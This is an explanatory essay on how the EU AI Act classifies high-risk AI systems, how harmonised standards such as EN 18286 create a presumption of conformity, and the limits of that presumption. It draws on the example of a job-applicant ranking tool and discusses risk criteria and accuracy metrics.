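# Standards, Validation and Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI

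## High-risk AI systems and the assessments the EU requires

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to risk. It bans a few practices, places few or no requirements on most systems, and sets its strictest product requirements for a class called high-risk AI systems. This class includes software that screens job applicants, marks exams or calculates credit scores, and AI that performs a safety function in many medical devices. Before such a system reaches the market, the company responsible for it must show that it meets the Act's requirements. Some of the organisations that use one must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. This work produces declarations, certificates, test reports and impact assessments,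 which people who never saw the tests may later treat as reasons to trust the system.

For example, a company might train a tool to rank job applicants, using old applications and hiring decisions. It sells the tool to a city administration, which recruits everyone from gardeners to social workers, and to a private logistics firm. Each customer feeds in applications and gets back a scored list, and a recruiter decides whom to invite. Under the Act, the company is the *provider* because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The city and the logistics firm are *deployers* because they use the system under their own authority.

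### A product-safety law

The Act follows a model the EU developed for toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set the aims a product must meet and leave the technical means to standards. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support EU law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities treat the product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that does not follow it must show compliance without this presumption.

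The current version of this model dates from 2008 and is called the New Legislative Framework. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) write in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the Act relies on it because AI is often part of products that EU law already regulates, and the Commission wanted to spare manufacturers a second, parallel assessment. The four work at Germany's national accreditation body and have some criticisms of the result. The Act also uses the framework to protect fundamental rights, which is a newer use of it. An engineer can test whether a lift holds its rated weight by loading it, but whether a tool that ranks job applicants discriminates depends a good deal on who applies and for what post.

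### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One is based on Annex I, a list of EU product laws. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law must also require a third party to assess the product before sale.

In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which already included vehicles. Most requirements for products in that section will come from sectoral law rather than directly from the AI Act.

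The Annex I route has gaps because it depends on older product laws, which legislators wrote without considering how AI might add to a product's risk. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical software. The Medical Devices Regulation requires third-party assessment of a custom-made device only if it is an implant of the highest risk class, so the AI in any other custom-made device is not high-risk under this route, even if a wrong output could kill a patient.

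The ranking tool takes the other route, through Annex III, which lists uses instead of products. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area only the specific uses that the annex names are high-risk, and recruitment and selection is one of them.

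Both routes depend on the system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore writes the text that determines whether its own product is high-risk, and much of the later assessment is made against that text. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place some limits on the provider's control. A line in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. Splitting a system into modules that look harmless does not help either, since the Commission assesses the combined configuration as one system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

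### The exemption that providers apply to themselves

A system with an Annex III use can still leave the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The exemption is open to a system whose provider intends it for at least one of these purposes:

- to perform a narrow procedural task;
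- to improve the result of something a human has already finished;
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- to do preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its purpose. As in data protection law, profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work.

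The provider decides all this alone, but must document its reasoning before marketing the system. According to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, the file must explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why, and why there is no profiling. National authorities can ask for the file but do not approve it in advance. The provider must also enter the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept that duty but deleted two fields from the entry, including the short summary of the provider's grounds, so the entry still shows which condition the provider relies on but not the reasons.

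The ranking tool almost certainly does not qualify for the exemption. Scoring applicants from their CVs looks like profiling, and the Commission's employment examples include nearly the same product, a matching tool that produces scores and "top 5" lists. The Commission treats that tool as high-risk even though recruiters keep full discretion to override the ranking, because the scores remain a primary input to the decision. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and adding it does not take a system out of that class.

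The same draft exempts related software that checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register, sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database, or schedules interviews. The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest, because the draft calls the CV database a "narrow procedural" tool but cites the letter of Article 6(3) that covers preparatory tasks. This is probably a slip, but providers will use this text to classify their own products.

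### What providers and deployers must do

Most of the duties fall on the provider. Seven articles contain the requirements for the system itself:

- **Article 9, risk management:** throughout the system's life, the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduces them until it judges the remainder acceptable.
- **Article 10, data:** the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose, and the provider must examine them for bias.
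- **Article 11, technical documentation:** before marketing the system, the provider draws up a file that demonstrates compliance, and it keeps that file current.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system must log events automatically, so that people can trace how it worked.
- **Article 13, transparency:** the provider supplies instructions from which a deployer can interpret the output and learn the system's accuracy and limits.
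- **Article 14, human oversight:** the design must let people monitor the system, resist relying on it too much, and disregard or stop it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and hold it throughout its life.

These requirements depend on the words "sufficiently", "acceptable" and "appropriate". The Act contains no figure for how accurate a ranking must be, or for how far the selection rates of men and women may differ.

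Besides meeting these requirements, the provider must set up a *quality management system*, the documented policies and procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products. Before the system is on the market, the provider must also carry out a *conformity assessment*, the procedure that demonstrates whether the system meets the requirements. For some systems this involves a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a state has designated for the task; for the ranking tool, the provider does the assessment internally. After the sale, the provider carries out *post-market monitoring*, collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use. *Market surveillance authorities*, the public bodies that enforce product rules, can intervene at any time.

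Deployers have fewer obligations. The city and the logistics firm must follow the tool's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, retain the logs they control, and report risks and serious incidents. Where they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also inform their workers before using a high-risk system on them, and tell applicants when such a system is involved in decisions about them. Article 27 also requires the city, as a public body, to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, but does not require one from an ordinary private employer using the same tool.

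Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a *substantial modification* (an unplanned change that affects conformity or alters the intended purpose), or uses a system outside the high-risk class for a high-risk purpose. If the logistics firm had set up a general chatbot to rank applicants instead of using the ranking tool, against the chatbot maker's clear instructions, it could have become responsible for meeting all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

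### Verification, validation, certification, accreditation

Four words from engineering and quality assurance recur in the documents, and people often use them loosely.

*Verification* means confirming with evidence that a system meets its specification, and *validation* means confirming with evidence that it meets the needs of a specific intended use. Suppose the specification requires the top fifth of the ranking tool's list to include 80 per cent of the people recruiters invited. A test on old applications can verify that, but it would not show that the tool helps the city find good social workers, because the recruiters may have been inviting the wrong people.

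*Certification* is an independent body's written attestation that a product, process or management system meets stated requirements. Jacobs and colleagues, drawing on the 2008 rules, explain *accreditation* as a national accreditation body's attestation that a conformity assessment body is fit to carry out a particular kind of assessment. Accreditation shows that a certifier has passed a check of its own competence, but it is not evidence about any system the certifier later certifies.

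The Act uses "validation data" in the machine-learning sense, to mean the data with which developers evaluate a trained system and tune its settings, for instance to stop it from memorising its training examples. This is much narrower than validation in the sense above, so a provider can have impeccable validation data without ever having validated its tool for a city's recruitment. The Act reserves "testing data" for an independent evaluation before marketing, but these too confirm only the performance that the provider expects.

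### When the rules apply

These duties are not yet binding. Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in Annex I products a year later. The Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed both dates, mainly because standards and national authorities were late.

| | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
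| AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation that made the change records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June, and it is dated 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force three days later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date, which cannot be right because it is earlier than both Parliament's position and the Council's decision.

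The rules are more lenient for older systems, and for the ranking tool this matters more than the headline dates. If the provider puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that once one unit has been lawfully marketed, the provider may keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. The logistics firm could therefore be using an unassessed tool well into the 2030s. For systems intended for public authorities, both the provider and the city must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

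### From a document to a system in use

Suppose the provider has completed every required step and signed an EU declaration of conformity, and the city's personnel office has a copy on file. The declaration states that the system meets the requirements of the Act, but an applicant, or a councillor who has to answer for the tool, wants to know whether it ranks this year's applicants for these posts competently and without unlawful discrimination. Four premises must hold for the declaration to support the claim that it does.

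1. **The requirements capture what matters to the people affected.** If a standard measures overall accuracy, and the harm falls on applicants with gaps in their CVs from illness or child care, a tool can satisfy the standard and still do the harm.
2. **The evidence is true and sufficient.** Someone must actually have run the tests, reported them honestly and included enough cases. A sample with eleven disabled applicants in it supports hardly any conclusion about disabled applicants.
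3. **The test conditions resemble the conditions of use.** Results from applications for office jobs at private firms may not carry over to care workers with foreign diplomas, or to a personnel office where one recruiter has four hundred files to get through by Friday.
4. **Neither the system nor its setting has changed in a way that matters.** The provider may have retrained the model since the tests. The city may have rewritten its job advertisements, and so changed who applies, while the software stayed exactly as it was.

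If any one of these fails, the inference is unsound. If the provider tested mainly on warehouse jobs, the logistics firm also has better grounds than the city for relying on the same declaration. The presumption of conformity settles who has to prove what in a dispute over compliance, but it adds no information about care workers.

The knowledge needed to check the premises is also divided among several parties. The provider has the test results but may never see the city's applicants, while the city sees the applicants but usually not the training data. The applicants would often be the first to notice that a requirement fails to cover something, but they see neither the test results nor the training data.

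## How a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity

On 14 October 2026 the European Commission cited EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, in the Official Journal. Since then, the provider of the ranking tool has had one harmonised standard to follow for the AI Act. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for quality management that the standard covers. The presumption does not extend to how accurately or fairly the tool ranks applicants, because the standards on those subjects were still drafts at the last full count, in July 2026.

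### From a request to a draft

The process starts with a written request from the Commission. For AI, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards bodies and committees from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. (CENELEC handles electrical and electronic technology, and CEN most other fields.) They had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and its working groups draft the standards.

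The European Commission issued its first request, M/593, in May 2023, before the Act had its final wording. It issued a second, M/613, in 2025 to match the law as adopted. The standards bodies call M/613 an amendment, although the decision behind it formally repeals the first request. The Commission wants standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

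Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards body. European Commission officials attend as observers. In February 2026 the Commission counted seven of them, five from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act takes effect. The observers explain the law to the experts and point out problems early, but they have no vote and do not write the standards.

European bodies prefer to adopt an international standard where a suitable one exists. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for quality management, but the Commission rejected it because its concept of risk and its objectives differ from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard, and the other drafts have also gone slowly. In February 2025, eighteen months before users of the standards were then due to comply, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found basic problems with how detailed the technical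 requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and how the committee had divided the subject among them.

### Enquiry, vote and citation

Once a working group has finished a draft, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. National members vote and comment on the draft, and other organisations with a formal link to the committee may also comment. Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, written at the start of the enquiry on the quality management draft, gives the enquiry's dates as 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. It counts 17 of these other organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation, the consumer organisation ANEC, and Equinet, a network of public equality bodies.

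The working group then revises the draft, and the members normally hold a formal vote on the final text. A vendor's catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that the vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July.

For the next three months EN 18286 was a finished standard without legal effect. A company could buy it and follow it, but gained no presumption by doing so, since the Commission still had to decide whether to cite it. The European Commission had planned to review the AI standards with its own staff and its science service, the Joint Research Centre, instead of the outside consultants it can use for such work. The reviewers' checklist comes from an agreement with CEN and CENELEC. Among its criteria are these:

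- the standard is consistent with EU law and does not reinterpret it;
- the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices;
- the tests are reproducible, so that others can verify the result objectively;
- the requirements concern the design and properties of the product, and not the competence or resources of the company.

EN 18286 fits the last criterion badly. Its enquiry draft has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence", as expected, since Article 17 of the Act regulates the provider's organisation. The checklist suits product standards, and the reviewers presumably read this criterion loosely or set it aside.

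The Commission cites the standard in a decision, in this case Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It used to publish such references in the part of the Official Journal for notices, but now publishes them in the part for legislation. This is one of several changes it made after a court ruling on the legal status of standards.

### What the presumption does, and how an authority can defeat it

Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform with the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If a standard covers only half of a requirement, the presumption applies only to that half, and the provider must show compliance with the rest in another way, for example with its own tests and a written argument. A provider can also follow only part of a standard, in which case the presumption applies only to what that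 part covers.

Suppose an authority doubts that the ranking tool's provider handles complaints properly. Without a harmonised standard, the provider has to explain its procedure and persuade the authority that it satisfies the Act. If a harmonised standard covers complaint handling, the provider can show that it follows the relevant clause, and the authority must then prove that the procedure doesn't satisfy the Act.

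The presumption of conformity can be challenged in several ways. If the authority finds eight months of unread complaints, the provider was not following the standard and never had the presumption. If the provider did follow the standard fully, the authority can still show that the Act requires more than the standard does, although that is harder. The standard itself may also be at fault. In that case, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. Withdrawal removes the presumption for every provider that relied on the standard, including those whose systems have drawn no complaints.

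The presumption of conformity may not bind a court in a private dispute. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), an Irish builder had sued the supplier of crushed rock that swelled beneath a youth centre in Dublin. The Court of Justice held that the presumption attached to a construction standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided under national sales law whether the rock was fit for its purpose. If the same reasoning holds for the AI Act, the logistics firm could sue over a useless ranking tool even if the provider had followed every cited standard. This is a reasonable guess but not settled law, because the case concerned an older directive on construction products.

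### EN 18286 and its Annex ZA

The word "quality" in the title of EN 18286 misleads anyone outside the trade. Smith points out that it means compliance with the Act's obligations for providers, not whether a product is good. The enquiry draft sets out how a provider should assign responsibilities, train its staff, control design, verify and validate its systems, manage data and suppliers, handle changes, monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents. The same requirements apply to makers of ranking tools and makers of medical software.

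The standard's legal weight depends on Annex ZA, the table at the back that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act. All harmonised standards have such an annex. Although the enquiry draft labels it "informative", which in standards normally means that users can ignore it, a lawyer should read it first.

According to Annex ZA, the presumption covers Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1). Article 17(1) lists what a quality management system must contain, including procedures for examining, testing and validating an AI system before, during and after development, and how often the provider carries them out. A provider that follows the standard can therefore presume that its procedures for testing its ranking tool are adequate, but the presumption doesn't extend to the test results. If the tests show that the tool places women who have taken maternity leave far down the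 list, the tool fails even though the procedures worked.

The first sentence of Article 11(1) requires only that the technical documentation exist before the system is marketed and be kept up to date. The next sentence requires the documentation to demonstrate compliance, but the presumption of conformity does not cover that duty, so the provider must still show that the documentation fulfils it.

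Article 17(1) makes the risk management system part of the quality management system. Under Annex ZA, EN 18286 supports the presumption only if the risk management system also complies with Article 9. The Commission has not yet cited a standard for Article 9. Until it does, the ranking tool's provider has to identify the risks to applicants, decide which ones are acceptable and justify those decisions directly from the text of the Act. If those decisions don't comply with Article 9, EN 18286 will not give that part of the provider's quality management system a presumption of conformity.

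The presumption does not cover anything else in the Act, including the requirements for the system itself in Articles 10 and 12 to 15. It also does not cover the later paragraphs of Article 17, such as the rule that a small company may apply these procedures in proportion to its size. Annex ZA explicitly states that applying the standard does not by itself fulfil the Act.

The publicity has been less careful. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything," then describes a clearer route to showing conformity, especially with Article 17. The description of a clearer route is fair. But a personnel officer in the city who reads "complies with EN 18286" in a sales brochure could easily think it means more than that, and conclude that somebody has checked the ranking.

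It is also legally unsettled whether the presumption covers Article 17, on quality management. In its 2025 request, the European Commission summarised Article 40 as giving a presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the system itself. That range excludes Article 17, although the Commission asked for a standard on it and Annex ZA lists it. The Commission and the standards bodies seem to have assumed that the presumption covers Article 17, but a provider whose quality system was challenged might still have to argue that it does.

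### The standards that are still drafts

The most recent full list of JTC 21's main projects is Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg's standards body issued in July. EN 18286 is the only standard on it that is both finished and written to cover one of the ten requested areas. The drafts that bear most directly on the Act's requirements are these:

| Subject | Draft | Stage in mid-2026 |
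|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry, from May |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | National draft edition, July |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Under development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development |
| Evaluation of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Under development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | National draft edition, July |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Under development |
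| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Under development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development |

The enquiry date for risk management comes from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Accuracy and robustness were two of the ten areas in the Commission's request, but the sheet lists no general European standard for either. For these areas it lists only the standard on computer vision, which is no use for a tool that reads CVs. The sheet covers only major projects, so the committee may have other work on accuracy and robustness.

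CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. That schedule would have missed the original August 2026 date for Annex III systems, and the postponement to December 2027 leaves a limited margin. EN 18286 took just under a year from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around May 2027, and any draft that entered enquiry after the end of 2026 would be cited too late for the December 2027 date. Providers also need time to read a standard, change their procedures and rerun their tests.

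Article 41 allows the Commission to write *common specifications* itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, deliver something that does not match the request, or fail to address fundamental rights sufficiently. A system that follows common specifications gains the same kind of presumption, but they are less voluntary than standards because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

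The European Commission has been reluctant to use this power. In February 2026 it wrote that it was not planning common specifications at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient. In the meantime, it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance could help the ranking tool's provider decide what to do but would not shift the burden of proof.

### Private bodies and public law

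Standards bodies have written the technical detail behind EU product law since 1985, and for most of that time few people outside industry objected. Objections have grown as the legal weight of standards has become clearer and as standards have begun to address questions such as discrimination.

In *James Elliott*, a case about crushed rock, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once it is cited, even though a private association wrote it. The Court based this partly on the Commission's control, which includes "detailed monitoring" of the work and a check of the final text. It applied that holding on 5 March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toys and on nickel, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.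 The Court ruled that the public's interest in free access to the law overrides those interests.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, argued that if cited standards are law, the public should know who writes them and who those people work for. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, require consultants to name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission already applies comparable rules to its own expert groups.

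The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply to drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that it would have to refuse access to these because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It said it had nothing to disclose about affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and when participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal who the other participants are or where those people work.

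That reading of the case is narrow, though a court might accept it. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho observed that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, so the question is open. The case for disclosure is also stronger than the Commission's date-of-citation argument suggests, because people can no longer object to a draft once it has become law.

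Outsiders cannot verify the complainant's allegation that large companies dominate the committee. The Commission holds no official statistics, but it cites a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login. A headcount is also weak evidence of who has the time to attend every meeting and write the text. An independent expert may be a consultant whose clients include a large technology company, which was the reason for the demand about clients.

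The committee's structure supports the critics less than one might expect. The working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment is convened by someone from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation that represents small firms. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. Such organisations can join any group and comment on drafts, as CEN-CENELEC (2026) told its committee officers, but they have only observer status in the technical committee itself. Their funding is also modest. The trade union confederation receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standardisation work, including AI.

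The standards bodies and the Commission defend the arrangement by appealing to expertise and consensus. Turning "appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can test requires people who have built and tested such systems, and most of them work in industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards and won't use one they find unworkable. A public authority writing the same rules alone would have fewer specialists and would probably write worse tests.

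This argument is good for measurement but much weaker for decisions such as how far the selection rates of men and women may differ before a ranking tool becomes unacceptable. On those decisions, a machine-learning engineer has no more authority than a recruiter or a rejected applicant. Consensus among the participants helps only if the people who bear the harm take part. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, seems to have had a similar worry. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* insists that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights or working conditions.

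Reaching consensus also takes time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures they decided on in October 2025 to speed up the work. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. If the public enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote.

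The standards bodies called the shortened procedure exceptional and temporary. They said that they had consulted the stakeholder organisations, though not that those organisations had agreed, and that the enquiry remained open to all members and stakeholders. But where the formal vote is skipped, CEN and CENELEC will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If Equinet spotted a flaw in the draft on bias, the text could be published, cited and used for years before it was corrected, and providers would have a presumption of conformity in the meantime. The only remaining check would be the Commission's review before citation. EN 18286 seems not to have been affected, since the catalogue records a formal vote on it.

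The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still made several suggestions on transparency, which her office announced two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission does not have to follow them, and it can only encourage CEN and CENELEC to open their procedures unless it finds a legal power to compel them.

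For now, access depends on the stage a text has reached. EN 18286 is part of EU law, so a rejected applicant can ask the Commission for a copy, or buy one. Drafts are harder to get. A reader commenting on Smith's post about the enquiry asked where people outside the CEN process could find the text, which was then open for public comment. The minutes are still not public, even for the finished standard. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 put its procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights in a guidance annex rather than in the requirements, and no public record shows who argued for that or why.

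## What standards specify and what they leave to the provider

A declaration of conformity can reassure the city only if the requirements behind it capture what matters to applicants. The Act states those requirements in general terms, so a lot depends on how standards spell them out. For instance, a standard on sex discrimination could require the ranking tool's provider to have a written procedure for checking whether the tool disadvantages women. It could also prescribe the check, requiring the provider to take at least 1,000 past applications for each type of post and divide the share of women the tool recommends by the share of men it recommends. Or it could set a minimum for that ratio, such as 0.8.

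These requirements cover process, measurement and performance, respectively. A provider that follows its procedure meets the process requirement even if its tool recommends hardly any women. The measurement requirement gives the city figures for comparing tools, but a tool with very poor figures still meets it. Only the performance requirement excludes a tool because of its results.

EN 18286, on quality management, mainly sets process requirements, such as having procedures for testing a system and deciding how often to use them. Part 10 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024) covers measurement, specifically how to quantify differences in a biometric system's performance between demographic groups. Testers need to know the make-up of the population but do not need detailed knowledge of the algorithm. ISO 15197:2013 sets performance requirements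 for the blood glucose meters that people with diabetes use at home. At least 95 per cent of a meter's readings must fall within 15 per cent of the laboratory value, or within 15 milligrams per decilitre where the laboratory value is below 100.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to check each of the Act's requirements. It separates controls (procedures, documents and safeguards) from tests of how a system behaves. All seven checks for human oversight are controls, including one that confirms an operator can take over from the system. Five of the seven checks for robustness and safety are tests. None of these fourteen checks sets a value the system must reach. The accuracy check covers only calibration, which is whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If 35 per cent of applicants were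 qualified, a tool that gave every applicant a 35 per cent chance of being qualified would pass this check but would be no use for ranking them.

### Acceptable risk in prEN 18228

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, sets out a process in which the provider identifies hazards, estimates how probable and severe the harm from each would be, compares the risks with its own criteria, reduces them, and evaluates what remains. The criteria must be objective, but CEN-CENELEC state in the draft's scope that the standard does not specify acceptable levels of risk.

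An objective criterion is useful because someone other than the provider can check it. If the provider decides that the tool may leave at most one in fifty qualified applicants off the recommended list because of a gap in their CV, an auditor can test whether the tool meets that limit. But a limit of one in five would be just as objective, and the draft contains no figure that would rule it out.

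The draft defines acceptable risk as the level people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". A provider of software that sorts job applications therefore has to work out what society accepts in that context. Annex C gives guidance on setting criteria for fundamental rights, and Annex D gives guidance on the evidence for them. Both annexes are informative, so a provider can ignore them. The draft also counts any interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person suffers no detriment, and it does not require severity to be a number. Both choices make sense for rights, but they make it harder for an outsider to show that a provider's criterion is too lenient.

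This approach seems to come from medical devices. The scope of ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard for that industry, contains the same sentence about objective criteria and acceptable levels, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers". But makers of glucose meters also have ISO 15197, which sets numerical requirements for their device, while makers of ranking tools have no comparable standard.

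Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) saw a related difficulty in the Commission's original proposal for the Act, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", having regard to the state of the art. They considered this requirement unworkable, especially if read narrowly. They thought Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits, were more open about the value judgements involved. The adopted Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" but still leaves them to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The state of the art gives them little help with that judgement, because prEN 18228 equates it with generally accepted good practice, and no such practice exists for how far the selection rates of two groups of applicants may differ.

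### What Article 15 means by accuracy

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". In machine learning, accuracy is the share of a system's predictions that are correct. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act uses the word more broadly. In its standardisation request, the Commission described accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy.

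Their main example is an app for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, that claims 99.8 per cent accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that told everybody they were healthy could score about as well. The Act's documentation rules help prevent such misleading claims. The provider must list the metrics it used, justify them for the system, and give the expected accuracy both overall and for the relevant groups of people. The Act does not prescribe the metrics or set criteria for a good justification.

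CEN and CENELEC are working on a general standard for accuracy, although its number has changed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues refer to it as part 2 of prEN 18229, which also covers robustness, while StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a part 4 that covers only accuracy and is meant for organisations in any sector. Two international standards may be closer to what the ranking tool does. ISO/IEC 4213 will cover how to measure performance on recommendation and other tasks, and ISO/IEC 23282 will cover how to evaluate systems that process language. Portail Qualité listed both as under development in July 2026.

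Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard to help providers with procedure but leave them the difficult decisions about which metric to use, how to weight different errors, what data to test on and where to set the threshold. Their example is the melanoma app, but the provider of the ranking tool faces the same decisions.

The choice of metric is one example. *Precision* is the share of recommended applicants who are qualified, and *recall* is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends. A provider that reports only precision gives no information about the qualified applicants the tool failed to recommend. Another common metric, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen qualified applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unqualified one. It covers the whole list, but a recruiter with four hundred files may read only the top, and two tools with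 the same AUROC could differ greatly in how many of their first twenty applicants are qualified.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do and to whom. When the tool recommends an unqualified person, a recruiter wastes an hour on an interview. When it overlooks a qualified one, that person may miss out on a job. Plain accuracy counts these errors as equal. The provider could weight one error more heavily, but someone has to choose the weight, and some philosophers doubt that such different losses can be measured on a common scale. A popular alternative is the F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a parameter for favouring one over the other. The parameter's effect is non-linear, so a reader of the final score can't easily tell what the provider favoured. Reporting precision and recall separately is clearer, but a provider still weighs the errors against each other when it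 insists on, say, 90 per cent recall and accepts 60 per cent precision.

Some questions about the test data look purely technical. Developers usually try to keep the proportions of groups, such as men and women, the same in the training and test data. Doing this for every combination of sex, age, ethnicity and qualification takes a very large dataset. With a smaller one, developers often match each characteristic separately, so the test data may contain the right number of women and the right number of older applicants but hardly any older women. Some people will also have applied for several posts. If their applications appear in both the training and test data, the provider learns less about how the tool will treat new applicants.

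The provider of a recruitment tool can compare its output only with the decisions of past recruiters, who may have invited the wrong people to interview, whereas melanoma researchers can at least compare an app's output with an expert diagnosis.

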